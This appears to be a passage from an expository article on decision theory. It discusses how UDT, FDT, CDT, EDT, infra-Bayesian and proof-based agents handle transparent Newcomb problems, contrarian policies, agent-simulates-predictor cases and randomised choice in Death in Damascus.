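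Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their formula for EDT takes the agent's initial beliefs as given and doesn't address how to construct them. They also concede a similar complaint about the smoking lesion, an older problem in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. EDT agents refuse to smoke because smoking would be evidence that they have the lesion. But if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and there would be no correlation between smoking and cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the agent's beliefs are false in that case.

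The agent that fears cosmic rays cannot make the same complaint, because its belief is accurate. The defender's question shows that an EDT agent is unlikely to fall into this trap by itself, but an agent already in it has no evidence that would lead it out.

Another reply is that the problem describes the agent's options badly. If a ray makes the agent do the opposite of what it has decided, the agent should evaluate its decisions, not the movements that follow. Deciding on the $100 is no evidence of a ray. It nearly always brings $100, and one time in a million it brings $1 and a hospital bill. Deciding on the $1 carries the same risk of a ray and nearly always brings $1, so EDT recommends deciding on the $100. This is convincing if the ray strikes after the decision. If the ray can alter the decision without the agent noticing, deciding on the $100 becomes evidence of a ray, and the agent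 again has a reason to settle for the $1.

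## When updateless theories gain by contradicting a prediction

After looking into the transparent boxes, CDT and EDT agents compare the acts still available to them, while a UDT agent also counts the effect of its policy on what the predictor puts in the large box. Whether a UDT agent gains by contradicting the prediction depends on which of its responses the predictor examines. Under the empty-box rule, the contrarian policy earns more than any other.

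### What each policy earns

Suppose that the predictor always knows the agent's policy but fills the large box wrongly 1% of the time, either leaving it empty when the rule says to fill it or the reverse. A conforming agent would take one box on seeing a full one, so the full-box rule says to fill it. The agent finds the box full 99% of the time and takes $1,000,000. The other 1% of the time it finds the box empty and takes both for $1,000. Its average is

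0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

A contrarian agent would take one box on seeing an empty one, so the empty-box rule says to fill the box for this agent. It takes both boxes 99% of the time, and the rest of the time it takes an empty box and leaves with nothing:

0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,990.

The other averages follow in the same way.

| Policy | Full-box rule | Empty-box rule | Both-cases rule |
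|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Always two boxes | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Conforming | $990,010 | $10,990 | $10,990 |
| Contrarian | $10,010 | $990,990 | $10,010 |

A UDT agent that knows the rule picks the policy with the highest figure in that column. It conforms to the prediction under the full-box rule, contradicts it under the empty-box rule, and always takes one box under the both-cases rule.

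Under the empty-box rule, leaving $1,000 beside an empty box costs the agent only $10 on average, because it rarely sees an empty box. In return, the predictor nearly always fills the box. The rule ignores what the agent does with a full box, so the agent can take both boxes when the box is full, which earns $990 more on average than always taking one. UDT prefers contradicting the prediction as long as the predictor fills the box correctly only slightly more than half the time (above about 50.025%).

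The predictor's conditional forecast is still true. Taking both boxes when the large one is full doesn't test it, and when the predictor errs and leaves the large box empty, the agent takes only that box, as forecast.

The agent also has to be very sure which rule the predictor uses. Let r be the probability it assigns to the full-box rule, and suppose the only alternative is the empty-box rule. Contradiction is then worth $10,010r + $990,990(1 − r), which exceeds the $990,000 from always taking one box only if r is below about 0.001. Conforming is the best policy only if the probability of the empty-box rule is below about one in 98,000. Between these limits, the UDT agent takes one box whatever it sees. So an updateless agent that knew only the problem's loose wording would probably not contradict a prediction.

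Under the unconditional rule, the value of the contrarian policy depends on what an otherwise perfect predictor does by default when both forecasts would be false. If it fills the box, the contrarian gets $1,001,000, and UDT recommends contradicting the prediction. If it leaves the box empty, the contrarian gets nothing.

### Whether functional and timeless decision theory agree

FDT reaches the same choices by considering each observation separately. Under the full-box rule, the predictor has worked out how the agent would respond to a full box. When the agent sees a full box and imagines taking both boxes, it therefore imagines that the predictor foresaw this and left the large box empty, so it takes only the large box. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* points out that the agent loses nothing by taking the $1,000 when the large box is empty, because the predictor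 did not examine its response to an empty box.

The empty-box rule reverses the two cases. The predictor has not examined how the agent would respond to a full box, so an FDT agent that sees one takes both boxes. If it sees an empty box, it takes only that box and leaves the $1,000, because it imagines that doing so would have led the predictor to fill the box. This assumes that the agent treats its responses to a full box and an empty box as separate outputs of its decision procedure. If it had to give the same output for both, it could only choose between always taking one box and always taking two, and it would choose to take one.

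Under timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT, an agent also chooses as if it were fixing the output of an algorithm. A version described on Arbital updates on what it sees. When an agent using this version sees a full box under the full-box rule, it still concludes that the box would have been empty if its algorithm had output "take both boxes", so it takes one box. It earns as much as any agent can from a full-box predictor, but according to Arbital, updating prevents it from getting the best score in some other problems.

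The same reasoning would lead it to leave the $1,000 beside an empty box under the empty-box rule, but updating on the empty box can prevent this. An agent that is sure it would leave the money should infer from an empty box that the predictor made an error. If it holds that error fixed while comparing its options, it concludes that taking one box brings nothing and that taking both would have led the predictor to fill the box by mistake, so it prefers to take both. UDT avoids this problem because it allows for errors when it chooses its policy, before looking.

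### The bonus again

A sceptic's bonus of more than $1,000 is enough to make an agent that chooses after looking contradict the predictor. It takes far more to move UDT under the full-box rule. Suppose the predictor is perfect and the sceptic pays b whenever the agent takes both boxes with the large one full or only the large one when it is empty. (A sceptic who paid only for a false conditional forecast would never have to pay.)

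The contrarian would take both boxes if it saw that the box was full, so the predictor leaves the box empty. The contrarian then takes only the empty box and collects the bonus b. Always taking one box and conforming to the prediction each earn $1,000,000, so UDT contradicts the prediction only if b is more than $1,000,000. If b is $1,500, a CDT or EDT agent that looks first gets $1,500, while a UDT agent gets $1,000,000.

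If the predictor wrongly fills the box or wrongly leaves it empty 1% of the time, a bonus of more than $1,000 changes what UDT does when it finds the box empty. It now gives up the $1,000 in the small box to collect the bonus, so it takes one box whatever it sees. The contrarian policy does better than this one only when the bonus b is more than about $989,900.

A UDT agent facing the empty-box rule contradicts the prediction even without a bonus. If the predictor is perfect, the sceptic would have to fine the agent more than $1,000 for doing so to stop it. The agent would then take one box every time and keep its million.

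### The announced city

Death in Damascus has no conditional rule when Death announces where he and the man will meet. The value of always going to the other city therefore depends on what Death does with someone he cannot truthfully warn, just as the contrarian's payoff under the unconditional rule depends on the default.

Survival is again worth 1,000, and the journey to Aleppo reduces the payoff by 1. A man who stays in Damascus whatever he hears can be told "Damascus", and he dies there with a payoff of 0. The table shows how a man who contradicts any announcement, but stays at home if he hears nothing, would do under several arrangements.

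| What Death does if no announcement would be true | Payoff of contradicting | What UDT recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the man alone | 1,000 | contradict |
| Announces a city anyway and waits there | 999 or 1,000 | contradict |
| Says nothing and finds him at home | 0 | no preference |
| Kills him at once, more painfully | below 0 | do not contradict |

If Death does leave such people alone, UDT may recommend a response that looks pointless once the announcement has been made. Suppose the journey lowers the agent's payoff by 1,200. On hearing "Damascus", a CDT or EDT agent stays and dies, because fleeing would yield 1,000 − 1,200 = −200. A UDT agent adopts the policy of fleeing if it hears "Damascus". Death then cannot truthfully say "Damascus" to this agent, so it never travels and gets 1,000. Even if Death mistakenly made the announcement 1% of the time, the policy would be worth 0.99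 × 1,000 + 0.01 × (−200) = 988.

The same agent would have no reason to flee if Death kept quiet and came for it at home, so its response depends on how it believes Death chooses whom to warn. (Refusing to deal with contrarians can also serve as a general defence of accurate predictors, which raises separate questions.)

### Contradiction as an infinite reward

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of infra-Bayesianism includes a formal way to handle predictions that an agent would contradict. In an interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Kosoy explains that an agent that could defy a forecast of what it will choose can't have a perfect model of itself or fully model a predictor that is modelling it. Kosoy therefore has the agent use a set of probability distributions instead of a single one and plan for the worst case, as one of the proposed changes to CDT did for the buyer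 in the Adversarial Offer.

Let E be the set of environments the agent might be in. It picks the policy π with the highest value of

min E(U; π, e),

where the minimum runs over all e in E. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, give the name Murphy to whatever selects the worst environment. (Diffractor is the name Appel uses there.)

To represent a predictor, they write a separate environment for each policy the predictor might attribute to the agent. If the agent ever acts differently from the policy written into its environment, it receives a very high or infinite reward, which they call Nirvana. Murphy minimizes the agent's payoff, and so avoids environments in which the agent would contradict the prediction. A contradicted prediction remains an outcome in the model, but it does not affect the worst case as long as some other outcome is possible.

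*Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, an introductory post from 2022, works through an example with $1 in the small box and $100 or nothing in the large one. In the opaque version, the agent gets Nirvana if it contradicts the prediction. Otherwise, it gets $100 for one-boxing or $1 for two-boxing. These are the worst cases for each choice, so the agent takes one box.

The transparent version has four policies and four environments. The table gives the payoffs for a perfect predictor that follows the full-box rule.

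| Agent's policy | Environment: always one | Environment: always two | Environment: conforming | Environment: contrarian | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | $100 | ∞ | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Always two boxes | ∞ | $1 | ∞ | ∞ | $1 |
| Conforming | $100 | $1 | $100 | ∞ | $1 |
| Contrarian | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | $0 | $0 |

Conforming would actually earn $100, but its worst case is only $1, the same as for always taking two boxes. This worst case occurs in the environment written for an agent that always takes both boxes. The predictor there wrongly believes that the conforming agent would take both boxes if it saw a full one, so it leaves the box empty. The agent then takes both, as the predictor also expected. Since the agent never sees a full box, its behavior never contradicts the false belief.

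If the predictor fills the box wrongly 1% of the time, every false belief about the agent's policy has some chance of leading to Nirvana. Even a small chance of an infinite reward has infinite value, so Murphy has to choose the environment that matches the agent's real policy. Conforming is then worth 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $1 = $99.01, more than any other policy, so the agent makes the same choice as UDT.

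The empty-box rule does not need this repair. For a perfect empty-box predictor, the same calculation gives the contrarian policy a worst case of $101, against $100 for always taking one box and $1 for each of the other policies. If the predictor wrongly expects the contrarian to take both boxes on seeing an empty one, it leaves the box empty, and the contrarian then contradicts the prediction by taking only that box.

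*Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, a later part of Kosoy and Appel's sequence, describes this difference in general terms. A perfect predictor is harmless if the agent has to make a bad situation worse to prevent it from arising, as the contrarian does with an empty box and the man with the expensive journey does when he hears "Damascus". The difficulty arises when the agent has to give up something in a good situation to make that situation possible, as with a full box under the full-box rule.

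The post also extends the theory to the difficult cases by giving Nirvana a probability that is positive but smaller than any positive real number. It proves that the resulting agent chooses the same policy as UDT whenever there is a single environment that depends on the agent's policy. The proof assumes that the agent starts with the correct description of the problem. An agent that had to learn from experience that it faced a perfect full-box predictor might never do so, because it would first have to treat an empty box as evidence about what it would do with a full one.

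The unconditional rule is a worse fit. If there is one environment for each forecast, the contrarian policy contradicts both forecasts, so even its worst-case reward is infinite. The agent would contradict the forecast to get a reward that exists only as a modelling device. The theory rules this out by requiring a hypothesis to assign every policy at least one outcome other than Nirvana. The contrarian policy has none, so the problem needs a default before the theory can represent it.

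Some readers suspect that Nirvana just deletes the cases in which the predictor is wrong. One commenter on *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* suggested that the agent was just an EDT agent with no credence in false predictions. The reply was that this is true of the standard Newcomb problem but not of counterfactual mugging, in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An EDT agent that has seen heads refuses to pay, but the infra-Bayesian agent pays because the policy of paying is worth $499,950 on average.

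The reply shows that the theory does more than reproduce EDT, but it doesn't remove the suspicion about Nirvana, because in both problems the modeller decides which outcomes receive the infinite reward. One of the sequence's authors later commented that Nirvana no longer looked like a hack and now followed directly from a more elegant version of the mathematics.

### A test on Newcomb's problem

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small infra-Bayesian agent and ran it on the opaque version of Newcomb's problem. The small box held $1 and the large one $10 or nothing. The agent chose a probability p of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α read this probability and forecast one-boxing with probability

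p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

A perfect predictor forecasts one-boxing exactly as often as the agent one-boxes, and a predictor with accuracy α = 0.5 guesses at random. One-boxing has an expected reward of 10α and two-boxing 1 + 10(1 − α), so the best choice changes at α = 0.55. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box when α was above 0.55 and two boxes when it was below, and earned the highest possible reward.

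Aryal and colleagues gave the agent both the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The test shows that their program computes the best policy when given the right description of the problem. An EDT agent would make the same choices. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that it also takes one box here, but they say it does so for the wrong reason. They also report success in Death in Damascus.

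These results are irrelevant to contradicting a prediction, because the agent sees nothing before it chooses. It can't respond differently to a full box and an empty one, so it can't adopt a contrarian policy.

### Schwarz's objection and the reply from policies

The best policy can require an agent to make a choice that looks absurd. Under the empty-box rule, about one UDT agent in 100 sees an empty box and $1,000, and leaves with nothing. Under the full-box rule, nearly all UDT agents leave $1,000 that they can see and could take without losing the million.

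In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz calls FDT's recommendation in the transparent problem insane, and the same complaint applies to UDT. His example is a man who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Under FDT, he should refuse, because the blackmailer would probably have left him alone if he were the sort of person who refuses. Schwarz replies that the man is already being blackmailed, so he can no longer choose to avoid it. Schwarz stipulates that the blackmailer is very reliable but not infallible, and that nothing like this will ever happen to the man again, so refusing cannot protect him in the future.

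Schwarz also questions the claim that FDT agents do better. Among agents that see the same thing, CDT agents never do worse than FDT agents. FDT agents look more successful only if one also counts how often each kind of agent sees a full box.

Those who evaluate whole policies reply that these frequencies should count, because they depend on how the agent would choose. The UDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind when it sees an empty box. An agent that would take the $1,000 there would face an empty box 99% of the time under this rule, and would average about $11,000 instead of $990,990. No available policy combines the contrarian's usual full box with the $1,000 from the rare empty one, so the best policy includes a loss when the box is empty.

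Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to count such effects when they result from the agent's own dispositions. He compares the question to that of an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its whole life. The engineer might choose FDT, but the answer would depend on the environment. If somebody set out to punish FDT agents, the engineer should build something else. In a passage that Schwarz quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to problems where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what it does or would do. This excludes a predictor that punishes agents for the theory they follow, but not the empty-box rule, which depends only on how the agent would respond to an empty box.

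The remaining disagreement is about whether the engineer's answer is also right for an agent that is looking at the money. According to UDT it is, because the agent would have chosen this policy beforehand and has learned nothing that the policy did not cover. Schwarz can reply that the agent has learned that the box is empty, and that no response will put a million in it now. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement about such cases from neutral premises.

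Schwarz would rather change an agent's preferences than its decision theory. A proud CDT agent would refuse to pay the blackmailer because it would hate to give in. He does not recommend this approach for Newcomb's problem, which he thinks practically never arises, but it would work there. A CDT agent that valued proving the predictor wrong at more than $1,000 would be contrarian, and under the empty-box rule it would earn $990,990, the same as the UDT agent. Under the full-box rule it would earn only $10,010, so the engineer would have to know the rule before choosing the agent's preferences. A UDT agent that learned the rule before seeing the boxes could switch from contradicting to conforming with the same preferences.

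## Agents that can work out the prediction or their own choice

An agent that has the predictor's program and enough time to run it may be able to calculate a prediction it hasn't been shown, so a closed box is hardly different from a transparent one. An agent that has its own program may also be able to calculate what it will do, which can ruin its reasoning even when there is no predictor.

### Choosing by proof

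Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, wrote UDT as a program, using an idea he developed with Nesov. The world is a program that contains the agent's program, and the agent has the code of both. In Newcomb's problem, the world program runs the agent's program twice. One run determines whether the large box is full, and the other counts as the choice. A is the number of boxes that the agent's program returns, and U is the payoff that the world program returns.

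This agent uses proofs instead of probabilities. It has a formal system S, which is a set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. Slepnev's example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express facts about programs. For each act a, the agent looks for a proof in S of a statement of the form

A = a ⇒ U = u,

or "if I do a, I get u". It then does the act with the highest u. So that the search always ends, Slepnev gives the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that reports at once whether S proves a given statement.

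The two runs of the agent's program must return the same answer. S can therefore prove the following from the world program alone, without examining how the agent decides:

- A = 1 ⇒ U = 1,000,000
- A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000

An agent that finds these two statements takes one box.

### Absurd conditionals

The difficulty is that S may prove other statements of the same form. In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. If S proves that the agent will not take one box, it also proves "if the agent takes one box, it gets $0", and the same statement with $42 or a billion dollars in place of $0. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov 2012) considers an agent that happens to find the $0 statement before the correct one. The agent compares $0 with $1,000 and takes both boxes. The $0 statement is then true, because the agent does not take one box.

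Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, explains how S could come to prove such a thing about the agent, using a simpler choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Suppose that the agent tests possible payoffs for each bill in a fixed order and stops at the first one that S proves. For the $10 bill it starts with $0, and for the $5 bill it starts with $5. Then

1. Suppose S proves that the agent does not take the $10.
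2. S then also proves "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0".
3. The agent tests that statement first, so it values the $10 bill at $0 and the $5 bill at $5.
4. It takes the $5, and so does not take the $10.

S can reproduce this argument because the order of the tests is part of the agent's program. S therefore proves the statement "if S proves that the agent does not take the $10, then the agent does not take the $10." By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if X is provable in this system, then X" also proves X. So S proves that the agent does not take the $10, and the agent takes the $5.

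Everything S has proved here is true, so a more reliable proof system would not help. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, more thinking would not help either, because the agent's own choice keeps the absurd statement true. A little uncertainty would not prevent the mistake, since an agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can still make it when reasoning about the case in which it does. The EDT agent that gives an act probability zero has a similar problem, because it has also ruled out the act it needs to evaluate.

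### A contrarian clause that never fires

Nesov's remedy was to add a clause at the start of the program, which Slepnev calls playing chicken with the universe. This is the diagonal step. The full program is

1. For each act a in turn, check whether S proves A ≠ a. If it does, do a immediately.
2. For each act a, find a payoff u for which S proves A = a ⇒ U = u. If some act has none, give up.
3. Do the act with the highest u.

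In step 1, the programmer deliberately makes the agent contrarian. If S proves that the agent will not take an action, the agent takes it.

If S is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, the clause never takes effect and the agent always goes on to step 2. Suppose S proved A ≠ a for some act a. The agent would then do the first such act it checked, although S had proved that it would not. S would therefore have proved something false, so it would not be sound.

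This also removes the absurd conditionals. S proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it also proved that one-boxing pays $42, the two payoffs would contradict each other, so S would prove A ≠ 1, which a sound S cannot do. The agent therefore finds only the correct payoffs and takes one box.

The clause can take effect even if S is consistent, that is, free of contradictions. Slepnev originally wrote that it would take effect only if S were inconsistent, and changed this to "unsound" after a reader objected. A proof in the comments on his post leads to an example where the difference matters. Adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a system S that is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent. Since an inconsistent system proves everything, S proves that S proves A ≠ 1. If the agent checks one-boxing first, S also proves that the clause makes it take one box, so S proves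 A = 1 and therefore A ≠ 2. But S does not prove A ≠ 1, so when the agent consults its oracle, it moves on to two-boxing. There it finds the proof of A ≠ 2, and the clause makes it take both boxes, so it gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

### What a predictor can know

A sound S cannot prove that the agent will take one box, because A ≠ 2 would follow. The argument above can still show this because it assumes that S is sound, which S cannot prove about itself. Slepnev thinks that if S is PA, the argument probably works in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which prove that PA is sound. If so, a predictor that reasons in ZFC could know that the agent will take one box, and fill the large box without risk of error.

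The contrarian clause does not interfere with this forecast as long as the agent cannot derive it. Suppose instead that the predictor adds the forecast "A = 1" to the agent's axioms. S now proves A ≠ 2, so the agent takes both boxes and the new axiom is false. Adding "A = 2" would make it take one. Like the Contradictor, the agent is easy to predict from outside but has no true forecast that it could be given in this form. (The proof that no program can tell whether every other program will halt uses a clause of the same kind.)

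Nesov notes that the diagonal step can also prevent a forecast from being made, without making it false. Suppose a sound predictor announces only what it can prove about the agent's choice, and the agent would contradict anything the predictor proved. The predictor then never finds such a proof, so it announces nothing.

Benson-Tilsen finds the diagonal step unappealing because the agent deliberately limits its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its program would keep the clause. But for agents that test payoffs in a known order, Benson-Tilsen proves that no essentially different method is guaranteed to work. Such an agent has to start its tests for every act with a payoff at least as high as any it could receive, because with any lower starting payoff it chooses badly in some problem. If S proved that the agent would not do some act, the agent would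 overvalue that act and end up doing something S had ruled out. This contradicts the soundness of S, just as the diagonal step does.

### Doing without an oracle

Real programs have no oracle, and if a program halts, PA can prove what it returns by writing out the whole run. The agent can at most avoid finding such a proof before it decides. In Nesov's finite version, the agent knows a length L within which its search will find proofs of the correct payoffs. If an absurd conditional had a proof of length L or less, combining it with a correct one would give a proof of A ≠ a only a few steps longer than 2L. So the agent first checks all proofs up to that greater length, and if it finds one that A ≠ a, it does a. If S is sound, no proof of A ≠ a is that short, so no absurd conditional has a proof of length L or less.

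One commenter objected that the length of this check is part of the agent's program, so increasing it might also increase L. Nesov accepted that this could happen with some agents, although in Newcomb's problem the proofs do not depend on how the agent works. A predictor with more time than the finite agent uses can run the agent's program to the end, so it does not need stronger axioms.

### Agent simulates predictor

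The agent may have more computing time than the predictor. Gary Drescher proposed a problem of this kind in April 2010, and Slepnev's *Example decision theory problem* (2011) presented it as "agent simulates predictor". The predictor cannot run the agent's program in full, so it reasons from a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power. The agent runs the predictor's program, learns the prediction, treats the contents of the large box as fixed and takes both boxes. The predictor can work out that this will happen, so it leaves the large box empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent with less computing power might have received $1,000,000.

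The extra computing power lets the agent work out what is in the box, as if the box were transparent, and the agent chooses as a CDT agent would. A forecast of two-boxing therefore comes true, unless a sceptic's bonus of more than $1,000 makes the agent contrarian.

A commenter pointed out that the original problem does not specify what the predictor does if it finds no proof either way. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a post by the user orthonormal, has the predictor leave the box empty in that case. The post then compares two cases in which one side has stronger axioms and the other can search through more proofs.

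| | Agent searches | Predictor searches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | ZFC proofs up to length N | PA proofs of any length | one box, which is full |
| Agent simulates predictor | PA proofs of any length | ZFC proofs up to length N | both boxes, with the large one empty |

The agent here, which has no diagonal step, looks for a proof that some act pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing. It acts on the first proof it finds, and if it finds none, it takes both boxes.

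Both results depend on the following fact. If ZFC has a short proof that a program returns either 1 or 2 within a fixed time, it also has a short proof that the program returns 1 if and only if PA proves that it does. This holds because PA can prove what the program returns by writing out its run, and ZFC proves that PA is sound.

In the first case, the predictor fills the box if and only if PA proves that the agent takes one box. ZFC has a short proof that PA proves this if and only if the agent does take one box. The agent therefore finds a proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no proof that either act pays more than that, so it takes one box. PA proves that it does, and the predictor fills the box.

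In the second case, the program with the time limit is the predictor, so its run can be written out as a proof in PA. Whether the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty, the agent finds a proof of what two-boxing pays ($1,001,000 or $1,000, respectively) and takes both boxes. All of this has a short proof in ZFC, so the predictor forecasts two-boxing. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* reports the same pattern when the agent and the predictor both have greater powers of deduction, an idea it credits to Jessica Taylor.

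A commenter on the first post pointed out that the agent in the second case cannot prove the predictor's axioms are consistent. As far as the agent can tell, the predictor might fill the box by mistake, so perhaps two-boxing is right. The commenter was still troubled that the agent proves that one-boxing pays nothing without also proving that it pays $1,000,000. Whether or not the agent's uncertainty justifies two-boxing, it gets $999,000 less than the agent in the first case.

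### Nesov's proposal to decide early

If the agent loses the money because it calculates too much, it could avoid calculating the forecast. Nesov suggests applying the diagonal step to the predictor. The predictor tries to prove that the agent will take one box, and fills the box only if it succeeds. The agent first checks proofs for up to M steps. If it finds a proof that the predictor will fill the box, it takes both boxes.

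If both proof systems are sound, the agent cannot find such a proof within M steps, because the predictor fills the box only after proving that the agent takes one box, and the clause would make the agent take two. The agent may still find a proof that *if* it takes one box, the predictor will fill the large one, which is enough for it to choose. If it then takes one box at once, its program may be short enough for the weaker predictor to follow.

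Slepnev asked whether the predictor would simply forecast two-boxing. Nesov replied that the agent should be unable to infer the forecast during those M steps, but should be able to infer what the forecast will be if the agent takes one box.

Wei Dai was still doubtful, and said that Slepnev did not understand this answer either. If the predictor fills the box, this can be proved by writing out the predictor's run, and the length of the proof is proportional to the running time. An agent that checks every proof up to a sufficient length must find it. Dai did not see how the diagonal step could prevent this, except by making the predictor leave the box empty.

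Nesov replied that the agent stops before it reaches that length, because M is very small compared with what the agent could do and the agent decides as soon as it has the conditional proof. This answers Dai's objection if the conditional proof is much shorter than the predictor's run. Nesov did not prove that it is, and he listed as an open problem how to prove that the agent takes one box and the predictor fills it.

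Suppose the predictor runs the agent for N steps and assumes two-boxing if the agent has not finished. If N is a large number with no short description, writing it down takes about log₂ N bits. A proof about the predictor has to quote its program, including N, so the proof must be at least that long. There are on the order of N strings of that length, so an agent that tries them one by one is likely to run out of time before it reaches such a proof. If N has a short description, such as a tower of exponents, this obstacle disappears.

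The agent also needs to know when to stop reasoning early, because an agent that always did so would do badly in problems that reward long calculation. Dai asked the related question of how the agent could tell which parts of the world it should keep unpredictable to itself. Nesov tentatively suggested that it might keep every fact unpredictable, as long as it could still prove what would follow from each of its acts.

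### Marion

Slimepriestess (2022), in *Breaking Newcomb's Problem with Non-Halting states*, describes an agent, Marion, who tries to work out what the predictor has done. If she concludes that the large box is full, she will take both boxes, and if she concludes that it is empty, she will take only the large box. She is following the contrarian policy, but she derives the forecast instead of seeing it.

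Suppose that Marion and the predictor reason equally well. If she is going to take only the large box, the predictor fills it. She works this out and decides to take both boxes, so the predictor leaves the large box empty. She works that out too and goes back to taking one. Neither ever reaches a conclusion, so Marion does not win the money, but the predictor also makes no forecast for her to falsify.

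Slimepriestess therefore adds a fallback clause. If this reasoning would never end, Marion takes only the large box. The predictor can foresee this, so it fills the box and she gets $1,000,000. The same clause gets her rescued in Parfit's hitchhiker. She would rather not pay a driver who is going to take her anyway, but trying to exploit his forecast leads to the same endless reasoning, so she falls back on paying him $100.

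One commenter objected that Newcomb's problem stipulates a predictable chooser, so someone who can foil the predictor has changed the problem. This objection is fair for the endless version. Slimepriestess replied that, with the fallback clause, Marion only checks whether she can outwit the predictor, finds that she can't, and takes one box as predicted.

Another commenter, Multicore, replaced the endless reasoning with searches for proofs. Without her fallback, Marion takes both boxes if she finds a proof that the large box is full, and otherwise takes only the large box. The predictor fills the large box if it finds a proof that she will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. Multicore thought neither would find a proof, so Marion would take only the empty box and get nothing, her worst possible result. This is correct if an oracle tells each of them when there is no proof.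 If the predictor had a proof that Marion takes only the large box, she could reconstruct it, prove that the box was full, and take both, so the predictor would have proved something false.

Multicore also suggested that a predictor with stronger axioms could find a proof and fill the box. But this works only if Marion's search stops at some point, because otherwise she could still reconstruct whatever proof the predictor found.

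A limit of that kind is also the obvious way to implement the fallback clause. Another commenter objected that no general method can distinguish endless reasoning from very long reasoning, although a timeout can approximate one. Suppose Marion gives up after an hour and takes one box. A predictor that can follow her reasoning for the full hour foresees this and fills the box. If a weaker predictor always settles on a forecast within ten minutes, Marion has time to work out the forecast and do the opposite.

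## Random choices and predictions stated as probabilities

A predictor that can follow all of Marion's reasoning still can't foresee her choice if she leaves it to chance. Suppose that an agent takes one box with a true chance r, meaning that nothing in the world at the time of the forecast settles what it will do. A predictor that has to name an act is right with probability r if it forecasts one-boxing and 1 − r if it forecasts two-boxing. If it forecasts one-boxing a fraction s of the time, its accuracy is

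s × r + (1 − s) × (1 − r).

This is an average of r and 1 − r, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. If an agent takes one box whenever a biased coin lands heads, and the coin lands heads 60% of the time, no predictor can be right about the agent more than 60% of the time.

The cap applies only if the predictor can't work out how the coin will land. It doesn't apply if the agent uses a program that generates random-looking numbers from a starting value and the predictor knows that value.

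Random choice limits a predictor's accuracy less than contradiction does. If an agent chooses randomly between two acts, the predictor can still be right at least 50% of the time by predicting the more likely act. But if the predictor has to show its forecast to a contrarian who does the predicted act only one time in ten, it is right only 10% of the time.

### Tossing a coin against Death

In Death in Damascus, if Death nearly always finds a man who picks a city himself but cannot foresee a coin toss, letting a fair coin decide raises the man's chance of survival from almost nothing to one half. Arif Ahmed turned this into an argument against CDT in *Dicing with Death* (2014).

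Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, goes through the calculation. For a small fee d, a merchant offers to toss a fair coin that sends the man to Aleppo on heads and keeps him in Damascus on tails. Survival is worth 10 and dying 0, and the journey costs nothing. If q is the man's credence that Aleppo is in Death's book, CDT values his options at

- staying: 10q
- fleeing: 10(1 − q)
- tossing the coin: 5 − d

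The toss is worth 5 whatever q is, because the coin is equally likely to miss Death wherever he is. Under CDT, one of the two cities is always worth at least 5, so CDT never recommends paying any fee for the toss. But if Death is right about 99% of the people who choose for themselves, each city is worth only 0.1 to an EDT agent, who would pay up to 4.9 for the toss.

Lu answers that nobody should pay for randomness he can get for free. The man could toss his own coin. Or his deliberation could leave him evenly undecided, as CDT's instability in this problem suggests, and whatever then breaks the tie may work like a coin. But Ahmed assumes that Death can foresee how the man breaks a tie. In *Dicing with death*, his reply to Ahmed, Schwarz compares the average payoffs under four assumptions about what Death can foresee.

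| What Death can foresee | CDT agent, if it ends up undecided | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − d |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better under the first two assumptions, so Ahmed's argument needs a Death who can foresee the tie-break but not the coin. Lu doubts that such a Death is possible, because a Death who simulated the man's deliberation would find him evenly undecided and learn nothing about where he would go. This is right if the tie-break is random, but not if the man has a habit such as picking the alphabetically first city.

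Schwarz accepts Ahmed's assumption for the sake of argument. CDT then rules out even indecision. Tossing the coin is unstable too, because a man who is certain he will toss it thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so he could save the fee by riding straight to Aleppo. Schwarz finds this less odd when the fee is large. If the man had to give up his arms for the toss, he might well wonder whether to go straight to Aleppo instead. Schwarz adds that one could still rank the unstable options, with tossing the coin first. A follower of CDT who adopted this ranking would buy the toss after all.

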